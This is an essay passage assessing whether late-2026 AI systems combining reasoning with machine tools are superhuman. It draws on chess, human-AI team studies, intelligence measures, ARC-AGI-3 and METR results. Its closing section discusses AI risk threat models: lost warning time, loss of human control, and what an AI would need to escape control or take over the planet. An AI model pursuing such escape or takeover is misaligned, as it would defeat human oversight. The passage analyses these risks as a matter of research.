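On this view, a person and a laptop can form a single mind, so the laptop's arithmetic belongs on the human side of any comparison. But the notebook qualifies only because Otto always has it with him, finds things in it easily and trusts it without question. A program that takes a minute to open and gives answers its user doubts would not qualify. Even when a tool counts as part of someone's mind, it may not work well with the rest of it.

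### How narrow the connection is

The most common reply to the laptop objection is that people exchange information with computers very slowly. *Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) cites an estimate that a person can communicate at most about 60 bits a second by speaking or reading, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. A modern computer can exchange about a billion bits a second, roughly 17 million times as many.

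Lawrence compares these communication rates with how fast each one computes. He puts a desktop computer at about 10 billion operations a second and the brain, very roughly, at 10<sup>18</sup>. Dividing each figure by the matching communication rate, with the human rate rounded up to 100 bits a second, gives about 10 for the machine and 10<sup>16</sup> for the person. He likens a person to a Formula 1 car with tyres as narrow as a bicycle's, which can put very little of its enormous power on the road.

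However, a billion bits a second is the rate between two computers, and a language model writes requests to its calculator much more slowly, at about 50 tokens a second. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log<sub>2</sub>(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, so the model can send its tools at most about 830 bits a second. That is about 14 times Lawrence's figure for a person, a useful lead but far smaller than 17 million times. The model's lead in reading is much larger. It can read a novel of 100,000 words in seconds, while a person reading 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours.

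The speed of each exchange also affects how often a reasoner can practically consult a tool. Suppose an engineer wants to check the stress in a beam after each of 10,000 small design changes. If typing a request and reading the answer takes her 30 seconds, the checks take 83 hours, while a program that needs a tenth of a second for each finishes in 17 minutes. In practice she would write a short program with a loop and read only the best result, so the slow connection would delay her very little.

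That shortcut works only if she can say in advance what counts as a better beam. When she looks for a fault in a large program, each test result changes what she wants to test next, so she has to read and think between tests. A language model has to do the same. The calculations take the same time for both, so the model's advantage here comes from reading and thinking faster.

### What a notebook can't add

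In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the programmer Alex Towell thinks Chollet is wrong about working memory. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can consider only about seven at a time, so she will miss any pattern that exists only in the combination of all 500. Going through smaller groups in turn doesn't help much, because there are about 1,500 trillion groups of seven, and the pattern may not show up in any of them.

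Towell's example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shape a protein folds into. That shape depends on simultaneous interactions among a great many parts of the protein. Biologists with supercomputers had worked on the problem for decades before AlphaFold largely solved it. Towell concludes that human intelligence suits the kinds of problems our ancestors faced, so Chollet's bound applies only to those problems.

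Seven items is too strict a limit for experts, who learn to treat a familiar group of things as one item. A chess master remembers a castled king and the pawns around it as a unit. But Towell is probably right that some patterns can't be grouped this way, and AlphaFold is good evidence of this.

AlphaFold is weaker evidence that a machine reasoner would use such a tool better than a person does. A biologist and a language model that run AlphaFold both receive only the predicted shape, and the model has no more insight than the biologist into how the program reached it. To have an advantage that people can't get from the tool, the machine reasoner would itself have to hold thousands of interacting parts in mind, which goes well beyond human-level reasoning with a computer attached.

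In Noahpinion, Noah Smith takes Chollet to mean that groups of people with ordinary computers can approach AI's level in science. He replies that each person has to understand a pattern and put it into words for the others, so the group can't use patterns that are too complex to explain, such as his "cloud laws". A machine could use them without simplifying them.

### Working without rest, and in many copies

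A machine can work all 168 hours of the week, while an office worker works about 40, so at the same speed it can do roughly four times as much. Copying it can multiply its output much further.

Copies are less useful on a single hard problem. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam reviews experiments with groups of AI agents and finds that adding agents helps much more with solving many problems faster than with solving harder ones. The gains often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He warns that there are fewer experiments than he would like and that better ways of dividing the work could change the result. The 10,000 copies that found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof show that a large group can sometimes solve a very hard problem, but nobody has reported how 100 copies with the same total computing time would have done.

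People can also run copies of an AI. If a lawyer with a laptop can rent 1,000 AI agents for an afternoon, copying is one more advantage she gets from a tool. She still can't read everything they write, so she has to either check only a sample or trust other agents to summarise it.

### What a narrow channel is good for

Lawrence thinks the narrow channel of human communication is useful as well as limiting, because it forces people to form detailed models of one another. He illustrates this with a scene that the playwright Beau Willimon described to him. A man comes home and finds his partner sitting in silence. He knows that her mother has been seriously ill, and he goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears, because she realises that he knows what has happened. Each understands a great deal even though they have exchanged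 hardly any information.

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) makes a broader version of this argument, tracing much of human intelligence to limits on people's time, computation and communication. A person who lives only a few decades has to learn from few examples. Someone who can't compute much has to break problems into parts. Because nobody can copy one brain into another, each generation has to teach the next, which lets knowledge build up over centuries.

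If these limits make people good at abstraction, a machine with a wider channel may reason worse. But Lawrence's argument explains only how people came to form abstractions. A machine might acquire them another way, such as by learning from human writing, as Genewein and colleagues think models partly do. Developers could also impose a narrow channel, for example by making a model summarise what it has read before it continues. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that more speed and memory always improve reasoning, but it doesn't imply that a fast machine can't reason well.

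### Freestyle chess

Chess is the longest-running test of people and machines working together. In June 1998, Garry Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3. Kasparov said this was because the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

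In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which any combination of people and computers could enter. Teams of people and programs did better than the strongest programs alone. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers, beating teams that included grandmasters. They were good at choosing which positions each program should examine more deeply, and at comparing the programs' answers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine could beat a strong player with a machine by using a better method.

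This supports the laptop objection, because people without special hardware got nearly all the benefit of machine calculation and added something of their own. But the human contribution shrank as programs improved. In a freestyle event in 2014, teams of people and programs still won more games than programs alone, but in 2017 a program playing without human help finished first. Today a person who overrules the best programs is much more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one.

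Suppose a program chooses the wrong move in a share *e* of positions. Its human partner corrects a share *c* of these mistakes but also replaces a share *w* of the right moves with wrong ones. The partner helps only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*, or equivalently, if *c*/*w* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

| Program's error rate | Right moves that a partner who corrects half the errors can afford to spoil |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6%, or 1 in 18 |
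| 1% | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |
| 0.1% | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |

As a game-playing program becomes more accurate, a human partner whose skill stays the same can become useless, because the program makes fewer mistakes for the person to correct and more good moves that the person might replace with worse ones.

El País' *¿El último invento del ser humano?* (2026) recalls that in 2023 an amateur reliably beat top Go programs by steering them into positions unlike those in their training. The amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against one of them, KataGo. El País concludes that people and machines have different blind spots, so together they will keep outperforming either alone. But another program had discovered the weakness by playing more than a million games, and Pelrine then learned to exploit it. The case shows that a person with a computer's help can still beat a superhuman program.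 It doesn't show that the program would usually play better if a person chose some of its moves.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. A *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

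| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Person with AI against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 (uncertain; could be zero) |

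AI helped people, but on average across the experiments, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. But in another on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent.

Someone who tossed a coin to choose between their own answer and the machine's would score 64 per cent on the reviews and 77 per cent on the birds. Someone who always chose the correct answer when either had it would score about 88 and 95 per cent, assuming the person and the machine made mistakes independently. The people judging reviews therefore chose only slightly better than a coin toss, while those judging birds came close to the best possible result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good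 at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

More than 95 per cent of the systems gave the person the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between person and machine in advance, and they found a small gain that could easily be due to chance. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ не замінить людей* reports a later proposal from researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and MIT to divide the work in this way, with machines handling memory and detecting patterns, and people supplying context and judgement. The article describes how such teams should work but no test of whether they do better.

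Most of these experiments predate capable chatbots, but later studies have found the same problem. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 doctors diagnosed difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those who couldn't scored 74, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports on about 1,300 members of the public who were given medical scenarios. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Many of those consulting the models left out important symptoms or ignored good suggestions. The models are now old, but better ones wouldn't automatically make their users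 describe symptoms more fully.

These results weaken Chollet's claim that people can get a machine's advantages through tools, because people can lose much of the benefit when they have to decide whether to accept a tool's judgements. But that problem hardly arises with a calculator, because people rarely reject its answer in favour of their own guess. They get nearly the full benefit of exact arithmetic, so the laptop objection is strongest against the abilities that the original argument relies on most.

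### Choosing the human baseline

Whether a combined system is superhuman depends on what the people in the comparison may use. Suppose a machine reasoner scores *m* on some task and a person scores *h*, both without tools. A calculator multiplies the machine's score by *k*<sub>m</sub> and the person's by *k*<sub>h</sub>. The machine's lead over a person without a calculator is *mk*<sub>m</sub>/*h*, but its lead over a person with one is

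(*m*/*h*) × (*k*<sub>m</sub>/*k*<sub>h</sub>)

If the machine reasons as well as the person, *m*/*h* is 1, and its whole lead comes from using the calculator better. In the invented example of four domains, calculation made the combined system five times as good as an unaided person at designing experiments. If a laptop makes a person four times as good at this task, the system is only 1.25 times as good as that person.

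The gap between *k*<sub>m</sub> and *k*<sub>h</sub> could widen. Genewein and colleagues expect faster computers to benefit people, but to benefit AI systems disproportionately. People may also take a long time to make full use of a new tool. In his talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan recalls that factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric power, and took about 40 years to redesign factories around it. He expects work with AI to need a similar reorganisation, and hopes it will lead to a human and AI "co-superintelligence", in which the person and the AI together perform at a superhuman level.

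If people may use AI as well as calculators, a system counts as superintelligent only if it outperforms people who are using it. Genewein and colleagues consider a similar definition, under which a machine is superintelligent only if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference. Chess programs probably meet this standard within chess. Genewein and colleagues reject the definition partly because it might be far too demanding, since people with powerful AI could become very capable. They also warn that the definition could make people seem unnecessary, although a machine would still need people to say which results they value.

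An organisation is even harder to outperform than one person with a computer, because it can divide work among thousands of such people. The automated laboratory tested 6,000 protein recipes in a round, which 240 researchers could match by testing 25 each in a month, and a large drug company could hire that many. The machine's main advantages over the company are that it costs less and takes less organising.

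Organisations are weaker at work that is hard to divide. Their members communicate at about 60 bits a second, so when a problem depends on many facts known to different specialists, they may spend most of their time explaining things to one another. A single system that has read all the specialists' papers could have an advantage over the organisation on such problems, even if it reasoned no better than any one specialist. That advantage would come from memory and fast reading, and better arithmetic would add almost nothing to it.

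## Whether today's combined systems are superhuman in general

By late 2026 the best combined systems had proved theorems that nobody could prove before. But when a testing organisation asked AI models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A system this uneven has no obvious overall level, so whether it is superhuman in general depends partly on how one judges its mix of strengths and weaknesses. Three well-known proposals give different answers.

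### A sum over every computable task

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that could apply to a dog, a chatbot or a prediction program alike. They define it as

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the *agent*, anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an *environment*, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. Chess is one environment, and guessing how many of two coins will land heads is another.
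- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence. The symbol Σ means that one multiplies each *V* by its weight, 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup>, and adds up the results.

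There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, halving it for each extra binary digit needed to describe the environment. An environment that takes 30 digits to describe therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 40.

IBM's Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that records how much reward each action has brought in each situation, takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten, and otherwise picks at random. A pocket calculator would score badly for the same reason.

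A combined system should do much better. Short programs follow exact rules, and a machine that can guess such a rule and then calculate its consequences should collect a lot of reward. But the weights make the score a poor guide to performance in the domains that matter to people. A program that imitated a human supplier in a negotiation would be enormously long, so skill at negotiating would add practically nothing to the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments take more than 100 digits to describe, but the few that take 100 or fewer determine nearly the whole result. Legg and Hutter didn't know where people would rank, but they thought humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

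The score also depends on the reference machine. If the machine described chess by the single digit 0, and everything else by a 1 followed by the usual program, chess would have a weight of one half, more than all other environments put together, and Deep Blue would score very high. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter later concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the measure is "entirely subjective". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging an agent's decisions across many environments, but rejects the preference for simplicity behind the weights. Nobody can calculate the score of a real system, because no program can compute *K* in general.

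### Ten abilities with a limit on each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of mental tests. The abilities are grouped into ten domains, each worth up to 10 points.

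| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Because of the limit, superhuman calculation can't make up for a weakness elsewhere. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so adding a perfect calculator couldn't have raised its score there.

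GPT-5 scored low on speed and memory, although both count as machine strengths in the argument about combined systems. It read, wrote and did simple sums quickly, but it was slow in the speed tests that involved reacting to a picture or moving a pointer. Storing memories here means learning from recent experience and remembering it later. A model that starts every conversation afresh can't do this, even if it has memorised much of the internet.

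Developers often work around such gaps with software, called a harness, that can put a whole project into the text the model reads or let it search a database for facts it can't recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality. But the argument about combined systems counts the harness as part of the machine. If a system with a database reliably remembers what a colleague told it in March, it can do the task, however it stores the information. Hendrycks and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that the workaround is expensive and fails on work that takes days or weeks.

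Even with the limits, a total can hide a failure. A system with 90 points but none for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system which retains nothing between sessions could be generally intelligent, whatever its total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a family of averages with an exponent *p* that controls how far strong domains can make up for weak ones, much like the exponent in the CES formula. With *p* at 1, GPT-5's average is the ordinary 57 per cent. At one half it is about 49 per cent, and as *p* approaches 0 it falls to 0 because GPT-5 scores zero in a domain.

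These scores are from October 2025, and newer models would probably do better, especially at reasoning and vision. But the scale stops at 100, the level of a well-educated adult, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system was superintelligent.

### Counting what a system learns

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) sets out in full the idea behind his later phrase "a conversion ratio". The paper defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its *priors* (built-in knowledge), its experience and how different the new situations are from earlier ones. Suppose two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. If they started with the same built-in knowledge, the first is far more intelligent on this definition, although a spectator who watched them play afterwards would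 see no difference.

A calculator multiplies extremely well but learns nothing, so it has no intelligence in this sense. Connecting one to a language model gives the system more built-in ability, which the measure discounts. The calculator could still raise the system's intelligence indirectly if it helped the system master an unfamiliar task with less practice.

For a fair comparison, people and machines should start from similar priors. Chollet proposes tests that assume only what psychologists call core knowledge: an understanding that the world contains objects and that some of them pursue goals, along with a grasp of small numbers, simple arithmetic and basic geometry. He designed the ARC puzzles this way.

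However, a machine that learns inefficiently can still perform better than any person. If a machine had to study a billion case histories to become a better doctor than any human, patients would still be right to prefer it. Chollet's measure matters most for work that nobody has done before, because there are no past cases to learn from.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also judge intelligence by the range of goals and environments it covers, but they argue that reducing this range to one number requires arbitrary choices. If one way of weighting the tasks gives a machine a score of 3.56, another equally plausible way will give it a very different one.

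The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term *savant systems* for AI systems that are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. A savant system needn't go through a stage at which it resembles a person, although many writers expect AI to progress from narrow ability to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence. Schneider notes that developers would have to make chatbots worse at some things to give them the abilities of an ordinary human. Anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning of superintelligence could therefore miss its development.

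Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of abilities "familiar intelligence" and the machine pattern "strange intelligence". A machine may solve a very hard problem and then make a mistake no child would make. They don't think such a mistake proves a lack of general intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that people lack it. They also don't think a high IQ test score proves that a machine has broad abilities.

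Today's systems fit Schneider's description of savant systems well. The ideal combined system in the argument falls between savant systems and superintelligence, because it is at least human-level at everything but may be only average at most things.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as human and machine minds work differently. This is less convincing. Chess programs work very differently from human players, but people have no regular advantage over the best ones. A machine's different design explains why its weak points are in unexpected places, but doesn't imply that it is worse than people there.

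In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that it does. They pointed out that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the systems scored in 2025 fail the standard of the well-educated adult, which requires matching such an adult across the full range of abilities. The disagreement is mostly over whether a few serious weaknesses disqualify a system that is otherwise very capable.

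If Chen and his colleagues are right that the leading models of February 2026 had human-level reasoning, the claim about combined systems has already been tested. Those models could also calculate exactly by running programs, so they should have been general superintelligences. A month later, every one of them failed a set of simple video games.

### The games in ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it in as few actions as possible. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent.

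The scores exaggerate the gap a little. On each level, the standard is the second-best of ten people who play the game for the first time, and a system receives

(human actions / AI actions)<sup>2</sup>

up to a maximum of 1. If the person needs 10 actions and the machine 100, the machine gets 1 per cent. A score of 63 per cent could mean that a system solves every level with about 26 per cent more actions than that person, or that it plays some levels very well and fails others.

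Scores then rose quickly. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 got 30.2 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra got 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

The two headline figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so they don't show the effect of the harness exactly. ARC Prize's results for each setting do:

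| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long histories to fit. This is roughly the difference between thinking through a whole game and starting each move with only a page of notes. More reasoning helped a great deal with the standard harness, perhaps because the model had to redo earlier reasoning, but it made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. The better result cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

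The same reasoner lost more than a third of its score here because of how the software handled its memory. This counts against the argument's third premise, that engineers can join human-level reasoning to machine abilities without loss. The example also shows that such a loss may be easy to repair.

It is much weaker evidence for the value of exact calculation. The Provider Adapter let Astra remember its own train of thought, which people do without any equipment, but added no new arithmetic or logic. The improvement therefore came from removing a handicap, which allowed the other machine advantages to take effect.

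The standard harness is fairer for comparing models because every developer's model gets the same treatment, but 99.9 per cent is the better figure for judging a combined system, provided that nobody built knowledge of the games into the software. Chollet makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that are open to every customer. Similar settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent. A harness made by hand for one game took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1 per cent on that game but left it at 0 on an unfamiliar one, so most of the relevant intelligence in that case came from the people who wrote the harness.

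ARC-AGI-3 offers some evidence that formal logic can help in unfamiliar situations. ARC Prize observed that Astra described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the state and plan its moves. Opus 5 had translated some tasks into algebra. In these cases, reasoning and formal logic seem to complement each other in the way the argument requires. But the games are computer programs with exact rules, so they suit this method unusually well, unlike a workplace dispute, which has no such rules to find.

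Training may also explain part of the rise. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, so the company could have trained the model on similar games, though there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 scored about the same as two rivals and improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on the games with the public format. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Chollet's definition counts practice on similar games as experience, so a perfect score after a lot of practice is weaker evidence of intelligence than a good score without any.

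### How long a task a machine can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by *time horizon*. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to models. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. On the original chart, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every four months.

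By spring 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the models' time horizons. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that the tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above that. A horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so measuring it requires the model to fail enough tasks. If it completes most of the longest ones, the result is only a lower limit, and a model with a horizon of 20 hours may look much like one with a horizon of 100.

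Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's update on 20 November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from 40 hours to a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months.

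Even a very long horizon wouldn't by itself make a system superhuman, because a person can, by definition, do each of these tasks in the stated time, and a model at its horizon fails half of them. The model may be faster and cheaper, which matters a lot in practice, but the chart doesn't compare its work with the best human work. The chart is better evidence that the reasoning half of a combined system has become roughly human-level at certain kinds of work.

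Most of those kinds of work have results that are easy to check, so METR added some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They had the same access to fast calculation on these tasks as on any others, so a lack of it can hardly explain the failures. However, METR's staff were judging proposals for their own field, and most human applicants may rarely produce useful designs either.

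Ordinary office work seems to fall between METR's easily checked tasks and its judgement tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google which suggest that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. In OpenAI's data, the length of task that AI can complete with an 80 per cent success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than one would predict by extrapolating METR's chart. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a program can mark, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work. Companies may also give their models harder tasks as the models improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

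### Persuasion

One surprising superhuman result of 2026 was in persuasion, which involves no proofs and very little arithmetic. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, June 2026) reported that AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

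This result counts against the idea that machines are superhuman only at tasks with exact answers, because persuasion is much closer to negotiation than to multiplication. A computer's speed and memory may have helped, since an AI persuader can recall a relevant fact at once and never loses patience, but exact calculation probably contributed little. The result doesn't cover every social skill. Persuading a stranger to donate takes one conversation, while an advocate for a new hospital may need to keep the trust of doctors, officials and neighbours for ten years.

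### Whether the weak spots are closing

Plenty of evidence from the past year supports the view that the remaining weaknesses will disappear one after another. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 per cent to almost 100 per cent in under six months. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 low marks for visual speed, but a year later OpenAI was selling models that fill in forms and navigate software. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports OpenAI's claim that one of them, GPT-6.1 Terra, does this more than three times as fast as the company's flagship. On an internal OpenAI benchmark, it made errors 16.7 per cent of the time, compared with 53.6 per cent for its predecessor.

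AI may also be speeding up the repairs. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. It saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. The estimate is again based on tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress elsewhere. Anthropic also removed most of the key evidence from the public version.

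The opposite view is that each repair fixes only one weakness, and that the weaknesses share a cause which faster calculation can't remove. Models often do badly when a test changes, which supports this view. In July, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* noted that the model scored over 90 per cent on the first two ARC benchmarks but only 7.8 per cent on the third. Skill at the older puzzles had carried over only weakly, although part of the gap came from the harness. Similarly, in October the company Artificial Analysis filled much of its intelligence index with secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reports that the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent overnight, while expensive American models did well. The American results suggest that not all language models share the weakness.

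These two views are compatible. The weaknesses seem to be shrinking, but mainly because developers have built better reasoners and given them better memories. Calculators and proof assistants were already available in March, when the leading models could hardly play the games in ARC-AGI-3. Astra may have used formal rules to win them in September, but it first had to work out the rules itself.

Late-2026 systems are not superhuman in general under the strict definition. They are far better than people at parts of mathematics and apparently at some kinds of persuasion, close to a skilled person on many tasks lasting up to a week, and worse than people at some work that needs judgement. One of Bostrom's two definitions requires superiority only in "many" domains, and someone using it could reasonably say that these systems already qualify.

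A new test can help show which weaknesses remain, because developers haven't had a chance to train for it. Once the ARC games were public, a high score on them could reflect practice. METR's request for useful evaluations is harder to practise for, since each design has to add something METR's researchers don't already have. If a later model designs a useful evaluation on its first attempt, without special training, that will be better evidence of general ability than another perfect score on familiar puzzles.

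## What the argument means for catastrophic risk

Late-2026 systems are not generally superintelligent, but the argument about combined systems still matters for catastrophic risks such as a man-made pandemic or a lasting loss of human control over AI. If the argument is right, nobody will be able to study a machine that is only human-level before a superhuman one exists. And if a machine can cause a catastrophe by being superhuman in just a few fields, its weaknesses elsewhere offer little protection.

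### Lost warning time

Many plans for making AI safe assume that machines will stay near the human level for a while after reaching it. During that period, researchers could study how the machines behave, and governments could write rules while people were still able to overrule the machines. If combining human-level reasoning with machine arithmetic and logic is enough to produce superintelligence, that period would not occur.

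Yampolskiy, who holds that general AI and superintelligence are the same thing, concludes that people will be less able to control AI and will face the problem of controlling it sooner. He also expects a machine that can learn a field to go quickly from below human level to far above it. The record on this is mixed. A chess program first won a tournament game against a person in 1967, but it took another thirty years for one to beat the world champion in a match. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, a comparable rise took under six months.

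Superhuman arithmetic alone wouldn't take away people's chance to prepare. If a machine multiplied perfectly but lied no better than an ordinary person, people could still catch its lies by questioning it. Speed is a bigger problem. A model that writes 20 words a second produces 1,200 a minute, which would take almost five minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Keeping up with 1,000 copies would take nearly 5,000 readers, even if no copy had a thought that an ordinary person couldn't have.

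Others think that uneven progress gives years of partial warning. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that there is no single human level to pass, because people differ so much and because AI can be far ahead in arithmetic while behind in abstract reasoning. He thinks AI had already roughly matched an average person at many tasks by early 2025, and that society adapted fairly smoothly, with most users treating it like a clever but limited temporary worker. On this account, the stage that the argument rules out has already happened, and people have been able to learn from it. Aguirre still wants governments to stop development before AI becomes both autonomous and better than experts at nearly everything.

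A lack of early harm can also be misleading. If a harmful project needs five abilities and a system has only four of them, the project fails and nobody is hurt. The harm suddenly becomes possible when the system gains the fifth. Tests of each ability would have given some warning of this, even though the system had caused no harm before.

### Whether danger requires generality

Yampolskiy argues that AI doesn't have to be general to be dangerous, because superiority "in a few strategic domains" is enough. He doesn't list the domains, but hacking, designing diseases, and persuasion are plausible candidates. AI has already outperformed champion debaters at persuasion.

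The claim is easiest to defend when people use the AI as a weapon, because they supply the abilities it lacks. A group that wants to shut down a country's hospitals may already have enough money and general intelligence, and lack only the skill to break into the hospitals' computers. An AI with that one skill could then be enough.

Aguirre instead locates the main danger in the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He thinks societies can govern the risks from tools that lack this combination, as they do with other powerful technologies. He and Yampolskiy may partly have different catastrophes in mind. A narrow tool could help someone kill many people, but it wouldn't keep pursuing a goal after police arrested its users. A machine would need general ability to escape human control permanently, because it would have to cope with whatever people tried next.

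Noah Smith's bet, in Asia Times, is that AI could take control of the planet today if it had three things it still lacks:

- **Permanent autonomy and long-term memory.** The system would have to act without waiting for instructions and remember what it had done months earlier.
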